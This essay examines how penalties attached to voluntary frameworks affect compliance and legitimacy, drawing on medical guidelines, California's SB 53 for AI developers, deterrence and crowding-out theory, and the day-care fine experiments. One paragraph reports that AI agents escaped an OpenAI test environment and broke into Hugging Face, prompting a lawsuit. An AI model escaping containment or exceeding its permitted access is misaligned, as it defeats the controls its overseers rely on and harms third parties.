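# Penalties for departing from voluntary safety frameworks: effects on compliance and on legitimacy

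## How a voluntary framework comes to carry penalties

Professions and industries write rules for themselves. Medical societies publish advice on when to prescribe an antibiotic, trade bodies agree on what their members may claim in advertisements, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish safety documents in which they promise to test their models for dangerous abilities. Most of these texts start out voluntary, but governments, insurers and courts sometimes attach penalties to them later. In the 1990s France fined doctors who departed from certain national guidelines, and since January 2026 California has been able to fine the largest AI developers for departing from their own safety documents.

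There is dispute over whether such penalties make people behave better and whether the people who face them accept them. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and older industries because the Californian law has been in force for less than a year.

### Terms

A *guideline* is advice from a profession, industry or expert body on how to do a task, and it is not binding when it is written. Examples include a health agency's advice on which patients with a sore throat need antibiotics and a standards institute's advice on how to test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon.

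A *safety framework* is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a developer might promise to hold back any model that scores above a set mark on a hacking test. California's statute on these frameworks, SB 53, defines them more loosely as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the AGORA archive of AI laws). The legislature also found that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

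A *binding penalty* is a fine, loss of payment or loss of licence that an authority can impose for departing from a guideline or framework. An insurer imposes one when it takes back a doctor's fee for departing from a guideline. For AI developers, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Bad press and staff resignations may hurt a company more than a fine does, but they are not binding penalties, because no authority imposes them.

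*Compliance* is how closely a person's or company's actions match what the text requires. *Conduct* is what they do, measured independently of the text. In medicine, the share of a doctor's prescriptions that match the guideline measures compliance, and the drugs patients receive are conduct. For an AI developer, compliance might be the share of promised tests it ran, and conduct might be the tests themselves and the safeguards around the model.

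Compliance can rise without any improvement in safety. Suppose a developer promises ten safety tests before each release but runs seven, a compliance rate of 70%. A fine might induce it to run all ten. It might also induce the developer to promise only seven, which would raise compliance to 100% without making anyone safer. If the developer promises five and runs five, compliance is again 100%, even though it runs fewer tests than before. Readers of a study that reports only the percentage cannot distinguish these cases.

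*Legitimacy* is the belief among regulated people that a rule and its enforcer are entitled to be obeyed. People can comply even when legitimacy is low. A doctor may follow an insurer's prescribing rule to keep her fees while thinking that the insurer has no right to influence what she prescribes. An AI engineer may run a test that the law requires and still think the officials responsible are unfit to judge such tests.

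### Five routes to a penalty

A voluntary text can become punishable in at least five ways, which differ in who holds the pen and who does the watching.

| Route | Who writes the text | Who detects a departure | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law makes the text itself binding | An expert body, profession or standards agency | Inspectors, or a public insurer that reads doctors' claims | The state or a public body |
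| A law makes a firm keep its own published promises | The firm | The firm itself, its staff, and any regulator or auditor with access | A court or regulator |
| Consumer law treats a broken promise as deception | The firm, or a trade body whose code the firm has joined | Customers, rivals, campaigners, journalists, regulators | A court or consumer authority |
| A payer refuses or claws back payment | A professional body or the payer | The payer, from invoices and records | The payer |
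| An association expels or fines members | The association | The association, often after a complaint | The association |

A legislature or ministry can make a voluntary framework binding by attaching a sanction to advice that experts wrote, whether or not the individual practitioner ever agreed to it. The French fines worked this way. Official status alone does not create a sanction. The French medical bulletin Prescrire (2008) judged that the guidelines then in force varied in legal weight and were mostly not very binding. SB 53 contains a small version of this route for AI. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document on reporting safety incidents, and a developer may then declare that it will follow that document instead of the state's own reporting rules. According to the text in AGORA, a developer that then fails to meet the federal guidance violates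 Californian law, even if the guidance is not binding under federal law.

The idea of penalising a firm for breaking its own promises is older than the AI industry. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) proposed, as a response to corporate crime, that each company write its own rules of behaviour, that the government ratify them, and that breaking a ratified rule be an offence. A compliance group inside the company would watch for breaches and recommend discipline. The paper also discusses partial versions that already existed in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals.

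SB 53 follows much of this plan but leaves out ratification, so no official has to approve a developer's framework. It requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including its danger thresholds and its use of outside assessors. New York's RAISE Act, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), also requires large developers to publish and implement a framework. The European Union's arrangement falls between this route and direct legal adoption. Developers can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which sets criteria that their own frameworks must meet.

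Violations are hard to detect when the developer is the main source of evidence on whether it kept its own promises. California does not require outside auditors, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported, and at a hearing in August 2026 the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee called it "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the law also leaves unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework. A court would have very little basis for enforcing a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards, unlike a promise to run a named test, which is easy to check.

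Consumer law can treat a broken promise to follow a voluntary framework as deception. This needs no special statute, because the law already penalises false statements to customers, including a firm's statements about its own good behaviour. The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), on unfair commercial practices, lists falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct first among the practices that are always unfair. A summary of the directive by EU Monitor adds that a trader may not mislead consumers about the extent of its commitments under a code it has agreed to follow. A clinic that advertised its adherence to a professional code and ignored it would risk breaking this rule. Under Britain's official guidance, *Unfair commercial practices*, whoever is responsible for a code also may not use it to promote unfair practices.

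In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, under consumer law. The case arose from a July incident in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but broke its own internal policies. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance law but does not cite SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That is one four-hundredth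 of the SB 53 maximum, so the size of any award would depend heavily on how the court counts violations.

Private groups can try to do the same. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups name five AI developers as defendants and ask for court orders, not money. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53.

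The European consumer rules, however, cover only statements that could lead consumers to make a purchase or similar decision they would not otherwise have made. A safety promise to the general public is hard to treat as such a statement, and the victim of a cyberattack may never have bought anything from the company responsible. Consumer law is also harder to apply to a company that has promised nothing. The nuisance claim in the Californian suit helps because it rests on danger to the public and does not depend on any promise.

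**Withholding payment.** An insurer can decline to pay for a scan that the guideline does not recommend, or pay and recover the money after an audit. It already receives a bill for each item, so it can detect departures that appear on the bill, such as a needless scan, with little extra work. A careless examination may not show up this way. Similarly, a government department could buy access to an AI model on condition that the developer follow its safety framework, and stop paying if the developer did not.

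**Disciplining members.** A medical society can expel a doctor who breaks its code, and a trade association can fine a company. The same body writes the rules, hears complaints and decides penalties, often with no legislation behind it. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, treats self-regulation as a range that runs from private arrangements without legal rules to delegated rules that the state enforces. The effect of expulsion depends on where the association falls in that range. Expulsion may end a career if the law allows only members to practise, but otherwise the member may lose little more than the right to use a logo. An AI association could in principle fine or expel a developer in the same way. The agreement on responsible development that the White House organised and major AI companies signed in 2026 is weaker, since NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes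 it as nonbinding.

The routes can overlap. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework and, borrowing from consumer law, also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer has done so. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt from that prohibition.

### Why the author of the text matters

A doctor who faces a fine under a national guideline can change her treatment, argue that her patient is an exception, or pay the fine. She can also adjust the paperwork, for instance by recording a diagnosis that makes the prescription fit the guideline. But she cannot change the guideline, which experts set, so an investigator can still judge her by it.

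An AI developer can also change the standard. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the Act does not require anyone's consent to the change. The website KnowTechie quoted a supporter of the bill who argued that it would lock companies into promises they had already made. The same article reported OpenAI's admission that it might "adjust" its safety standards if rivals moved faster. Being able to amend the framework weakens the commitment, but the commitment still has some force. On a plain reading, a developer that breaks its framework in March and amends it in April has still broken the March version, and it must defend the amendment in public. The Act does not set how demanding the framework has to be. Rewriting a framework so that existing or planned conduct no longer departs from it is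 called *dilution*, and it is the main reason for caution in applying results from medicine to AI.

When the payer writes the rule, it can tighten the text to save money, and doctors may suspect that it has. Prescrire reported that French health bodies sought to influence prescribing both to promote good practice and to cut costs, so the suspicion may be justified. Members of an association who vote on their own code can weaken it, though less freely than a developer can weaken its own framework, because each member needs the others to agree.

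### Three questions, and what can answer them

Three questions apply to every study of a penalty: whether compliance rose, whether conduct or outcomes improved, and whether those regulated accepted the rule. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. Doctors may comply to avoid a fine they despise, or approve of a guideline but forget to follow it. Better compliance may also fail to make patients healthier, even when the guideline's text has not changed. Prescrire held that a responsible doctor will sometimes depart from official advice, because patients differ and because reliable evidence may contradict the recommendation. A fine that discouraged those departures would raise compliance but harm some patients.

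Theory can show why a penalty might work or backfire, and under what assumptions, but not how large the effect is. A controlled experiment randomly assigns people or firms to face a penalty or not, so a difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce is due to the penalty. The results may not apply outside the experiment, particularly when it takes place in a laboratory with only a few dollars at stake.

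When a government introduces a rule for everyone at once, researchers usually have to compare results before and after, and comparing only the averages can mislead. Suppose a region's doctors order 120 unnecessary scans in one month and one fewer each month after that. The government introduces a fine at the end of the first year, and the decline continues at the same rate. The monthly average falls from 114.5 in the first year to 102.5 in the second, so someone comparing only the averages would conclude that the fine prevented 12 scans a month, even though it had no effect.

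An *interrupted time series* guards against this error by comparing the trend of a measure before and after the rule takes effect. In its common form the researcher fits an equation to the monthly figures:

Y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·(t − T)·D(t) + error

Y(t) is the number of scans in month t, T is the month in which the rule starts, and D(t) is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The term b is the existing trend, c is any sudden jump when the rule starts, and d is any change in the slope afterwards. In the example, c and d are both zero. The method still fails if something else changed in the same month, such as the price of a scan or a newspaper scandal. A comparison group that never faced the rule helps to exclude such causes.

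Comparisons of firms inside and outside an industry code are flawed in a different way because firms choose whether to join, and the careful ones may join first. Surveys and interviews are the most direct evidence on legitimacy, but they are poor evidence on conduct because people tend to describe themselves as more obedient than they are. Statutes, complaints and judgments show what an authority may punish and what it has tried to punish. But a complaint is one side's account, and a handful of cases cannot show what companies nobody sued would have done without the law.

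## Why a penalty might raise or lower compliance

Economists usually start by assuming that people break a rule when they expect to gain by it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, applied this assumption to offences ranging from burglary to tax evasion. In his account, a person commits an offence if he expects more benefit from it than from spending his time and money on something else. Offenders may have the same character as other people but face different costs and benefits.

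### The deterrence formula

Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

Y is what the offender gains, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the probability of conviction, and U translates money into satisfaction. For an actor who is neutral about risk, and so cares only about the average result in money, the formula reduces to a simple test. The actor departs from the rule when

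G > p × F

where G is the gain from departing and F is the fine. *Deterrence* is compliance that results from the expected cost on the right-hand side.

Suppose a company can save $10,000 by skipping a safety test, and the fine for skipping it is $50,000. The company breaks even on average if the chance of being fined is 20%, because the expected fine is then $10,000. At 10%, the expected fine is $5,000 and skipping the test gains the company $5,000 on average, while at 30% the expected fine is $15,000 and skipping loses $5,000.

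For this company, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment. Becker showed that the effects differ for people who care about risk. A larger fine does more to deter those who dislike risk, and a higher chance of conviction does more to deter those who enjoy it. People with experience of the courts commonly say that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and Becker cited estimates for seven serious crimes that mostly supported this. But those crimes included murder, robbery and car theft, so the estimates are weak evidence about hospitals or AI companies.

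Raising a fine costs the state almost nothing, but raising the chance of conviction takes inspectors and courts. If offenders were neutral about risk, the cheapest way to deter them would be a tiny chance of an enormous fine. Legal caps on fines rule that out. Under California's cap of $1 million per violation, an AI developer that gained $5 million from a violation would profit even if the state were certain to catch it, unless bad publicity cost it at least $4 million.

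Deterrence depends on how likely the actor believes a penalty is, which is why the research reviewed in *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) concerns the perceived risk of sanctions. A fine that nobody has heard of does not deter anyone, while one well-publicised case might frighten an industry even if the number of inspections has not changed.

Becker's model accounts for morals through a term for a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, which education might reduce. The fine is a separate term, so raising it doesn't change that willingness in the model. According to crowding-out theory, discussed below, a higher fine can change it.

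### When the actor can rewrite the rule

In Becker's model of crime, a higher expected penalty deters offenders, who cannot change the law. A company can amend its own safety framework, so a penalty for departing from it may lead the company to loosen its commitments instead of keeping them.

Suppose the company can rewrite the rule to remove the test requirement, at a cost of $6,000 in legal work, staff time and embarrassment. Skipping the test still saves $10,000, so the company gains $4,000 whatever the chance of a fine.

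| Choice | Net result at p = 0.1 | Net result at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the test and risk the fine | $5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Rewrite the rule, then skip the test | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Run the test | $0 | $0 |

When the chance of punishment is 0.1, the company departs from the rule by skipping the test. Raising the chance to 0.3 leads it to rewrite the rule instead, so measured compliance goes from zero to complete even though the company still skips the test. If an outside body controls the rule's text, the company cannot rewrite it, and the same increase makes the company run the test.

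More generally, the company compares the expected fine (pF), the cost of rewriting the rule (R), and the gain it gives up by complying (G), and picks the lowest. If R is less than G, no fine will make the company run the test, however large or likely. A stiffer penalty only moves it from breaking the rule to rewriting it. A regulator who wants the test run would have to make rewriting more expensive. If the company needed official approval for changes and this raised R to $12,000, a 0.3 chance of the fine would again be enough to make it comply. The government ratification in Braithwaite's 1982 plan for enforced self-regulation would have raised R in this way. SB 53's duty to justify changes in public also raises R, though probably by less.

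In practice, AI developers revise their frameworks for many reasons, and some revisions make them stricter. A company that has not yet published a framework can easily weaken it by promising little from the start, and critics will have no earlier version to compare it with. Another company may fully intend to run a test but delete the promise to avoid a fine if it slips up. Its conduct stays the same, but the public can no longer hold it to that promise.

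The example shows that dilution can be rational, but not that it is common. In *Rewards and Regulation*, Braithwaite (2002) gave a reason to expect such behaviour. He argued that firms are more likely to adopt a "fixer or game-playing mentality" towards regulatory power because they usually cannot compete it away as they can a rival's market share. He still thought punishment more useful than reward in regulation.

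### How a fine can weaken a good motive

*Crowding out* is the loss of a moral or professional motive when someone attaches a payment or fine to an act. The economist Bruno Frey did much to bring the idea into economics, and his evidence included work on tax compliance. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), built a model of how it could happen. In their model a person chooses how much good to do, a, so as to maximise

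(vₐ + vᵧ·y)·a − C(a) + μₐ·E(vₐ | a, y) − μᵧ·E(vᵧ | a, y)

The term vₐ is how much she cares about the good deed itself, and vᵧ is how much she cares about money. The incentive y can be a reward for acting or a fine for failing to act, and C(a) is what the deed costs her. The two E terms are what other people infer about her from her behaviour. She wants them to see her as public-spirited and not greedy, and the two μ terms measure how much she cares about each impression.

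When there is no fine, people who see someone do the right thing conclude that she cares about it. Once there is a fine, she may only be avoiding it. The fine therefore gives her a financial reason to act but reduces how much the act improves her reputation. Bénabou and Tirole note that the same can apply to how she sees herself, since people like to think that they act on principle.

Suppose a careful examination costs a doctor $100 worth of her time. She values doing right by the patient at $60 and being known as conscientious at $60, so she does it. An insurer then introduces an expected fine of $20 for careless examinations, and her colleagues start to assume that she is careful only to avoid it. If the reputational benefit falls to $10, her reasons for being careful total only $90, and she stops. An expected fine of $50 would bring the total to $120, and she would start again. These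 numbers are invented, but they fit Bénabou and Tirole's result that good conduct can fall as incentives rise over a wide range, possibly with a sharp drop when an incentive first appears. A small fine could therefore lower compliance even where a larger one would support it.

A fine can also change how people see the act it punishes. A parent who collects her child late from day care may feel guilty about keeping the teacher waiting. If the centre starts to charge for lateness, she may reason that she is buying extra childcare, and she may come late more often, as parents did in an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole cite. A doctor could take the same view of a fine for ordering a scan outside the guideline, and a wealthy company could treat the fine as a licence fee. This damage might outlast the fine, because the parent may go on thinking of late care as a service that is now free. If the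 fine had instead only obscured people's motives, ending it should make good conduct impressive again.

The size of a penalty carries information too. *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) examines penalties set by an official who may know things that the public does not. If she knows how willing people are to comply, a heavy penalty suggests that most are unwilling. This weakens the social norm, so she should set a softer penalty than she otherwise would. If she knows how much harm the offence does, a heavy penalty suggests that the harm is great. This strengthens people's own reasons to comply, so she should set a tougher penalty than she otherwise would. Engineers could thus infer from a large fine for skipping an AI safety test that the test matters or that their competitors routinely skip it.

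*Laws and Norms* also argues that strong incentives for one act can imply that people are generally selfish, which weakens the norm for other acts that only social pressure supports. For example, doctors could be fined for needless scans because scans appear on bills. The fine might weaken the norm of listening carefully to patients, which bills don't record, and a study that measured only scans would miss this effect.

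Bénabou and Tirole noted in 2006 that there is also much evidence that incentives work, particularly in workplaces, and warned against assuming that rewards and punishments always crowd out good conduct. Crowding out also requires a good motive to be there in the first place. An AI company that ran safety tests only to please customers would have no such motive to lose, though its engineers might have one.

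### Obedience without surveillance

Tom Tyler, a social psychologist at Yale, argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people obey mostly because they think the authorities are entitled to obedience. He surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Those who regarded the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to comply with the law. Their views of legitimacy depended on whether they thought the procedures were fair, and getting the outcome they wanted mattered less than theories of self-interest predict.

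In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler divides fair procedure into how an authority makes decisions and how it treats people. Fair decisions involve neutrality and voice (the chance for people to give their side). Fair treatment involves respect and trust, which includes a belief that the authority means well. The same reasoning applies to writing rules. Doctors who helped draft a guideline and believe it exists to protect patients have more reason to accept it than doctors who received it from an insurer trying to save money.

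A person who feels obliged to obey will do so even when there is no chance of being caught. That would be valuable wherever inspectors see little, as in a doctor's consulting room or an AI company's internal testing. The more people obey for this reason, the less an authority has to spend on monitoring.

Tyler's followers often add that deterrence is weak. *Obeying the Law in America* cites a review by Robert MacCoun, who found that people's estimates of their chances of being caught and punished explained about 5% of the variance in drug use. This is weaker evidence for their claim than it sounds, because 5% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, which is modest but not negligible. Also, if nearly everyone already thinks the risk is low, differences in perceived risk cannot explain much of the variance, even if a crackdown would change behaviour a great deal.

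It is also hard to tell from surveys whether respect for the police leads people to obey the law. Law-abiding people may find it easier to respect the police, and a cautious temperament could produce both. Re-interviewing the same people helps show whether the attitude or the behaviour changed first, but it does not rule out other causes.

It is also unclear how much procedure matters compared with substance. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* (Tyler and Sevier, 2014) considers whether courts earn public acceptance by finding the truth and punishing justly, or by following fair procedures. The difference matters for professional guidelines because a doctor who had a courteous hearing may still reject a fine if she thinks the guideline is medically wrong.

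Giving people a say in a penalty can raise compliance for reasons other than legitimacy. In an experiment by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld, which Bénabou and Tirole discuss, a mild penalty had no effect when the experimenters imposed it but raised compliance substantially when the participants voted for it. The vote also revealed how many people supported the rule, so participants expected more compliance from others, and these expectations largely explained how much they contributed.

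Companies are more likely than citizens to calculate whether to comply, because they employ lawyers to work out the odds of punishment, but the people who make their decisions also have consciences. *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (Braithwaite, 2005) describes research by Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson on whether business students would commit four types of corporate crime. Where the students held personal moral codes, those codes predicted their intentions better than threats of punishment did, though the threats mattered too. Students' stated intentions may not match what executives do with money at stake. In *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, a review of two books on why people obey the law, Rasmusen (2015) writes that nobody believes penalties motivate all compliance, and doubts that they are even the typical motive.

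An AI framework written by the developer itself is an odd case for Tyler's theory. The developer had full say over the text, so it has little basis to complain that outsiders imposed the standard, but it may still reject the officials who enforce it.

### Persuasion first, with penalties behind it

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite tried to combine these ideas in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and escalate only when it fails. They drew the options as a pyramid, with discussion at the base, warnings and civil penalties higher up, and loss of a licence at the top. If the company reforms, the regulator returns to milder measures.

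Braithwaite matches each level to a type of offender. Discussion suits companies that want to do right, and fines suit those that calculate whether complying is in their interest. If a company lacks the competence to comply, neither will help, and the regulator may have to remove the manager or withdraw the licence. Since regulators often cannot tell in advance which type a company is, they try the cheapest and most respectful approach first. Braithwaite would start this way even in nuclear safety, unless the regulator has compelling reasons not to. Starting gently should also make a later penalty seem fairer, because the company has had a warning and a chance to respond.

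Escalation can also help a regulator with a small enforcement budget deter more companies. Suppose 100 companies each face the test described earlier, where skipping it gains $10,000 and risks a $50,000 fine. The regulator can see every departure but can prosecute only 10 companies a year. If it picks at random among 100 offenders, each faces a 0.1 chance of a fine, so all of them skip the test. Instead, the regulator could warn everyone first and prosecute only companies that ignore the warning. If 20 ignore it, each faces a 0.5 chance of a fine and would do better to comply. The threat works as long as fewer than 50 companies ignore it. If all 100 do, the chance is back to 0.1 and they do better by skipping the test.

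The threat therefore depends on companies believing that other companies will take it seriously. Each company can also depart from the framework once without penalty before it receives a warning, which may be tolerable when the departure is a needless scan but not when it is the release of a dangerous AI model.

Critics object that regulators rarely have the evidence or the will to escalate through the pyramid. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that gradual escalation has proved hard to put into practice. He suggests that officials like the pyramid partly because it endorses their professional autonomy, so its popularity is poor evidence that it works. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, cite a government department that could not adjust its inspections because it deployed its staff and resources too inflexibly. Unlike the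 regulator in the example above, one that depends on a company's own reports cannot see every departure and may not know whether its warning had any effect. It may also hesitate to start an expensive case against a powerful company, and Braithwaite accepts that business can capture or corrupt regulators.

He replies that the state does not have to act alone. Campaign groups can expose offenders, organise boycotts, bring lawsuits and put pressure on regulators who have become too friendly with industry. He also proposes a bounty for whistleblowers, who could prosecute the company when the authorities fail to act and keep 25% of the penalty. This addresses the lack of evidence, because senior staff know what happened, and the lack of will, because officials no longer decide whether the case goes ahead. But California's AI law does not allow such suits, and campaigners would struggle to discover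 whether an AI company had run a private test. His reply is therefore most convincing where outsiders can see the conduct or insiders can profit from reporting it.

### Where the theories disagree

A rise in compliance after a fine is introduced is consistent with all these theories, so it is little help in choosing between them. Their predictions differ more sharply when only one feature of the penalty changes.

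| Change | Deterrence | Crowding out | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small fine replaces no fine | Departures fall slightly or stay level | Departures may rise | The effect depends on whether people accept the rule and its enforcer |
| Inspections increase but the fine stays the same | Departures fall | Departures may rise if inspections suggest distrust | Little change among those who already accept the rule |
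| The regulated help to write the rule | No change if the gain, fine and risk stay the same | No clear prediction | Departures fall |
| The authority abolishes the fine | Departures return to their old level | Departures may stay high if people now see them as purchases | Little change among those who accept the rule |

Responsive regulation also implies that the same fine should lead to better conduct if a fair warning came first, and that warnings should lose their effect where no one believes a penalty will follow. On a pure deterrence view, giving a warning instead of a penalty for a first offence should make first offences more common, because it lowers the expected penalty.

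Where regulated parties control the text of a framework, compliance could also rise because they have diluted its requirements. To detect this, a researcher would need to compare the text before and after the penalty and measure conduct against a standard that those parties cannot change.

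## What controlled experiments show about fines and inspections

In the best-known experiment on fines, described in *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parent was late. The parents' contract set no penalty for lateness.

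For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres posted a notice that parents who came more than ten minutes late would pay 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child on top of the monthly bill. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the paper's figures for each centre.

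| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. It rose in all six centres, so one group of parents cannot explain the result. Most parents were still punctual, however. The six centres had about 34 children each, so if every child attended five days a week, the share of pickups that were late rose from about 5% to about 10%.

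The fine was low, at 10 shekels, and did not increase with the length of the delay. Babysitters in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, and parents rarely came after half past four, so the fine bought half an hour of childcare at about the market rate. One explanation Gneezy and Rustichini offer is crowding out, with parents treating the fine as the price of extra childcare.

Their other main explanation is that the fine changed what parents believed about the penalty for lateness, without necessarily changing their morals. Before the fine, parents did not know what the owner would do if they were often late, and she might have expelled the child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Parents tested this over three or four weeks, found that nothing else followed, and came late more often. When the fine ended, they still had no reason to fear anything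 worse, which would explain why lateness did not fall.

Gneezy and Rustichini could not tell whether fines damaged people's sense of duty or revealed how mild the authority was. In the first case, a regulator should explain why the conduct matters and perhaps avoid small fines. In the second, it can keep small fines as long as a heavier sanction remains possible. The researchers also accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

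### Did the result hold up?

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In remarks quoted on the economics website Econlib, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. He also blamed behavioural economists for publicising the paper without scrutinising it.

In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment with some changes that Rubinstein had suggested, including getting the managers' consent for him to telephone them. They again used ten centres and introduced a 10-shekel fine at six. Lateness rose under the fine, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. They recorded each family separately and found that lateness increased most among families who had often been late before the fine. This suggests that the fine mainly made habitual latecomers feel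 freer to be late, rather than making punctual parents start coming late. The follow-up addresses some of Rubinstein's criticism, but it is a short note by the same researchers, who called their own statistical tests not entirely correct.

Other researchers later described the day-care situation to people in an online survey and asked how they would behave. Respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and returned to their earlier answers when it was removed. This weakens the claim that small fines generally backfire, but it does not refute the Haifa result, because people may be poor judges of how they would act at the end of a working day.

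A French town got the opposite result with real parents. Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began to fine late parents at its 32 municipal children's centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, estimated that late pickups fell by about 40%, from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The scheme differed from the Haifa fine in several ways:

- A working group that included parents and staff spent a year designing it.
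- The town told parents about the trouble that lateness caused staff and said less about the money.
- The fine ran from €1 to €10 per quarter of an hour, depending on the family's income.
- A family's first delay of up to 15 minutes was free unless it was late again that school year.
- The town could exclude the children of persistent latecomers, though it had not yet done so.

This was not a randomised experiment, and it had no comparison group. Only 11 centres had usable records for 2012, and the estimate for the whole town assumes that the other 21 were similar. The estimate exaggerates the fall if the centres with the worst problem kept the best records, and understates it if staff recorded fewer of the late pickups before they had to bill for them. At the 11 centres, late pickups in the first five months of the year fell from 271 to 157, but they rose at three of them.

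The town introduced all these features together, so nobody can tell which mattered. The possible exclusion fits the explanation that parents respond to what they fear might happen next. The consultation fits Tyler's account of legitimacy, and the larger fine fits simple deterrence.

### Fines that people choose for themselves

Laboratory experiments can separate the size of a fine from the way in which people came to face it. Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, recruited 102 students at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland and put them in anonymous groups of three. Each student received 20 points, worth about 45 cents each, and could keep them or give some to a common fund. Every point in the fund paid half a point to each of the three members. A student's earnings were therefore

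earnings = 20 − g + 0.5 × (total given by the group) − s

where g is what the student gave and s is a fine for giving less than the full 20 points. If everyone gives everything, each student earns 30 points, and if nobody gives anything, each earns 20. But whatever the others do, a student who gives all 20 points gets only 10 of them back, so giving costs 10 points. A selfish student would accept a fine of 4 points and keep the money, but would give everything to avoid a fine of 14.

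The experimenters imposed these rules on 42 of the students. The other 60 decided on each fine by majority vote. The table shows what share of the maximum students gave.

| Fine for not giving everything | Experimenters imposed it | Group voted for it | Group voted against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | – | – |
| 4 points | 38% | 64% | 22% |
| 14 points | 93% | 96% | 15% |

The large fine worked whether or not the group had voted for it, while the small fine had a statistically detectable effect only when the group had voted for it. The published version of the study, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006), reached the same conclusion. The comparison between 38% and 64% is based on 42 students in one condition and 36 in the other, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if voting had no effect. Some other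 laboratory experiments have found that weakly enforced rules imposed from outside raise contributions, so the failure of the imposed small fine may not be general.

Students who had voted against the small fine and lost gave 68%, slightly more than the 62% from those who had voted for it, so people probably didn't comply mainly to be consistent with their own vote. Tyran and Feld think students complied because they learned from the result what to expect from others. Students expected the other two group members to give about a quarter of the maximum when neither supported the small fine, and nearly all of it when both did. Those who expected more from others gave more themselves.

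If generous people tend to vote for fines, a group that adopts one might have given more anyway, just as the first firms to join an industry code may already be the careful ones. Tyran and Feld tried to rule this out by comparing people who had voted the same way but whose groups had reached different decisions. Both supporters and opponents of the fine gave more in groups that adopted it.

In *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010), participants played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, meeting one other member at a time. Two cooperators got 50 points each and two defectors got 40 each, but someone who defected against a cooperator got 60 and left the cooperator with 10. After ten rounds, the group voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine cut the defector's 60 points to 48, slightly less than the 50 they would have got by cooperating.

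A computer then decided at random whether to count the votes. If it ignored them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. It told the players whether the fine applied and whether their vote had decided the matter. Some people who had voted for the fine therefore got it because of the vote, while others who had voted for it got it from the computer. Comparing these people removes the difference in character between supporters and opponents. In that comparison, the fine's effect on cooperation was 40% larger when the group had chosen it.

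Even in the modified game, a player who expected the other to defect did better by defecting too, since two defectors paid no fine. With the payoffs above, cooperating was worthwhile only for a player who was at least 94% sure that the other would cooperate. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that choosing the fine as a group could lead everyone to expect cooperation. They also report that the effect did not come merely from what a vote reveals about the other players. This is slightly at odds with Tyran and Feld's explanation, in which the vote works largely as a signal.

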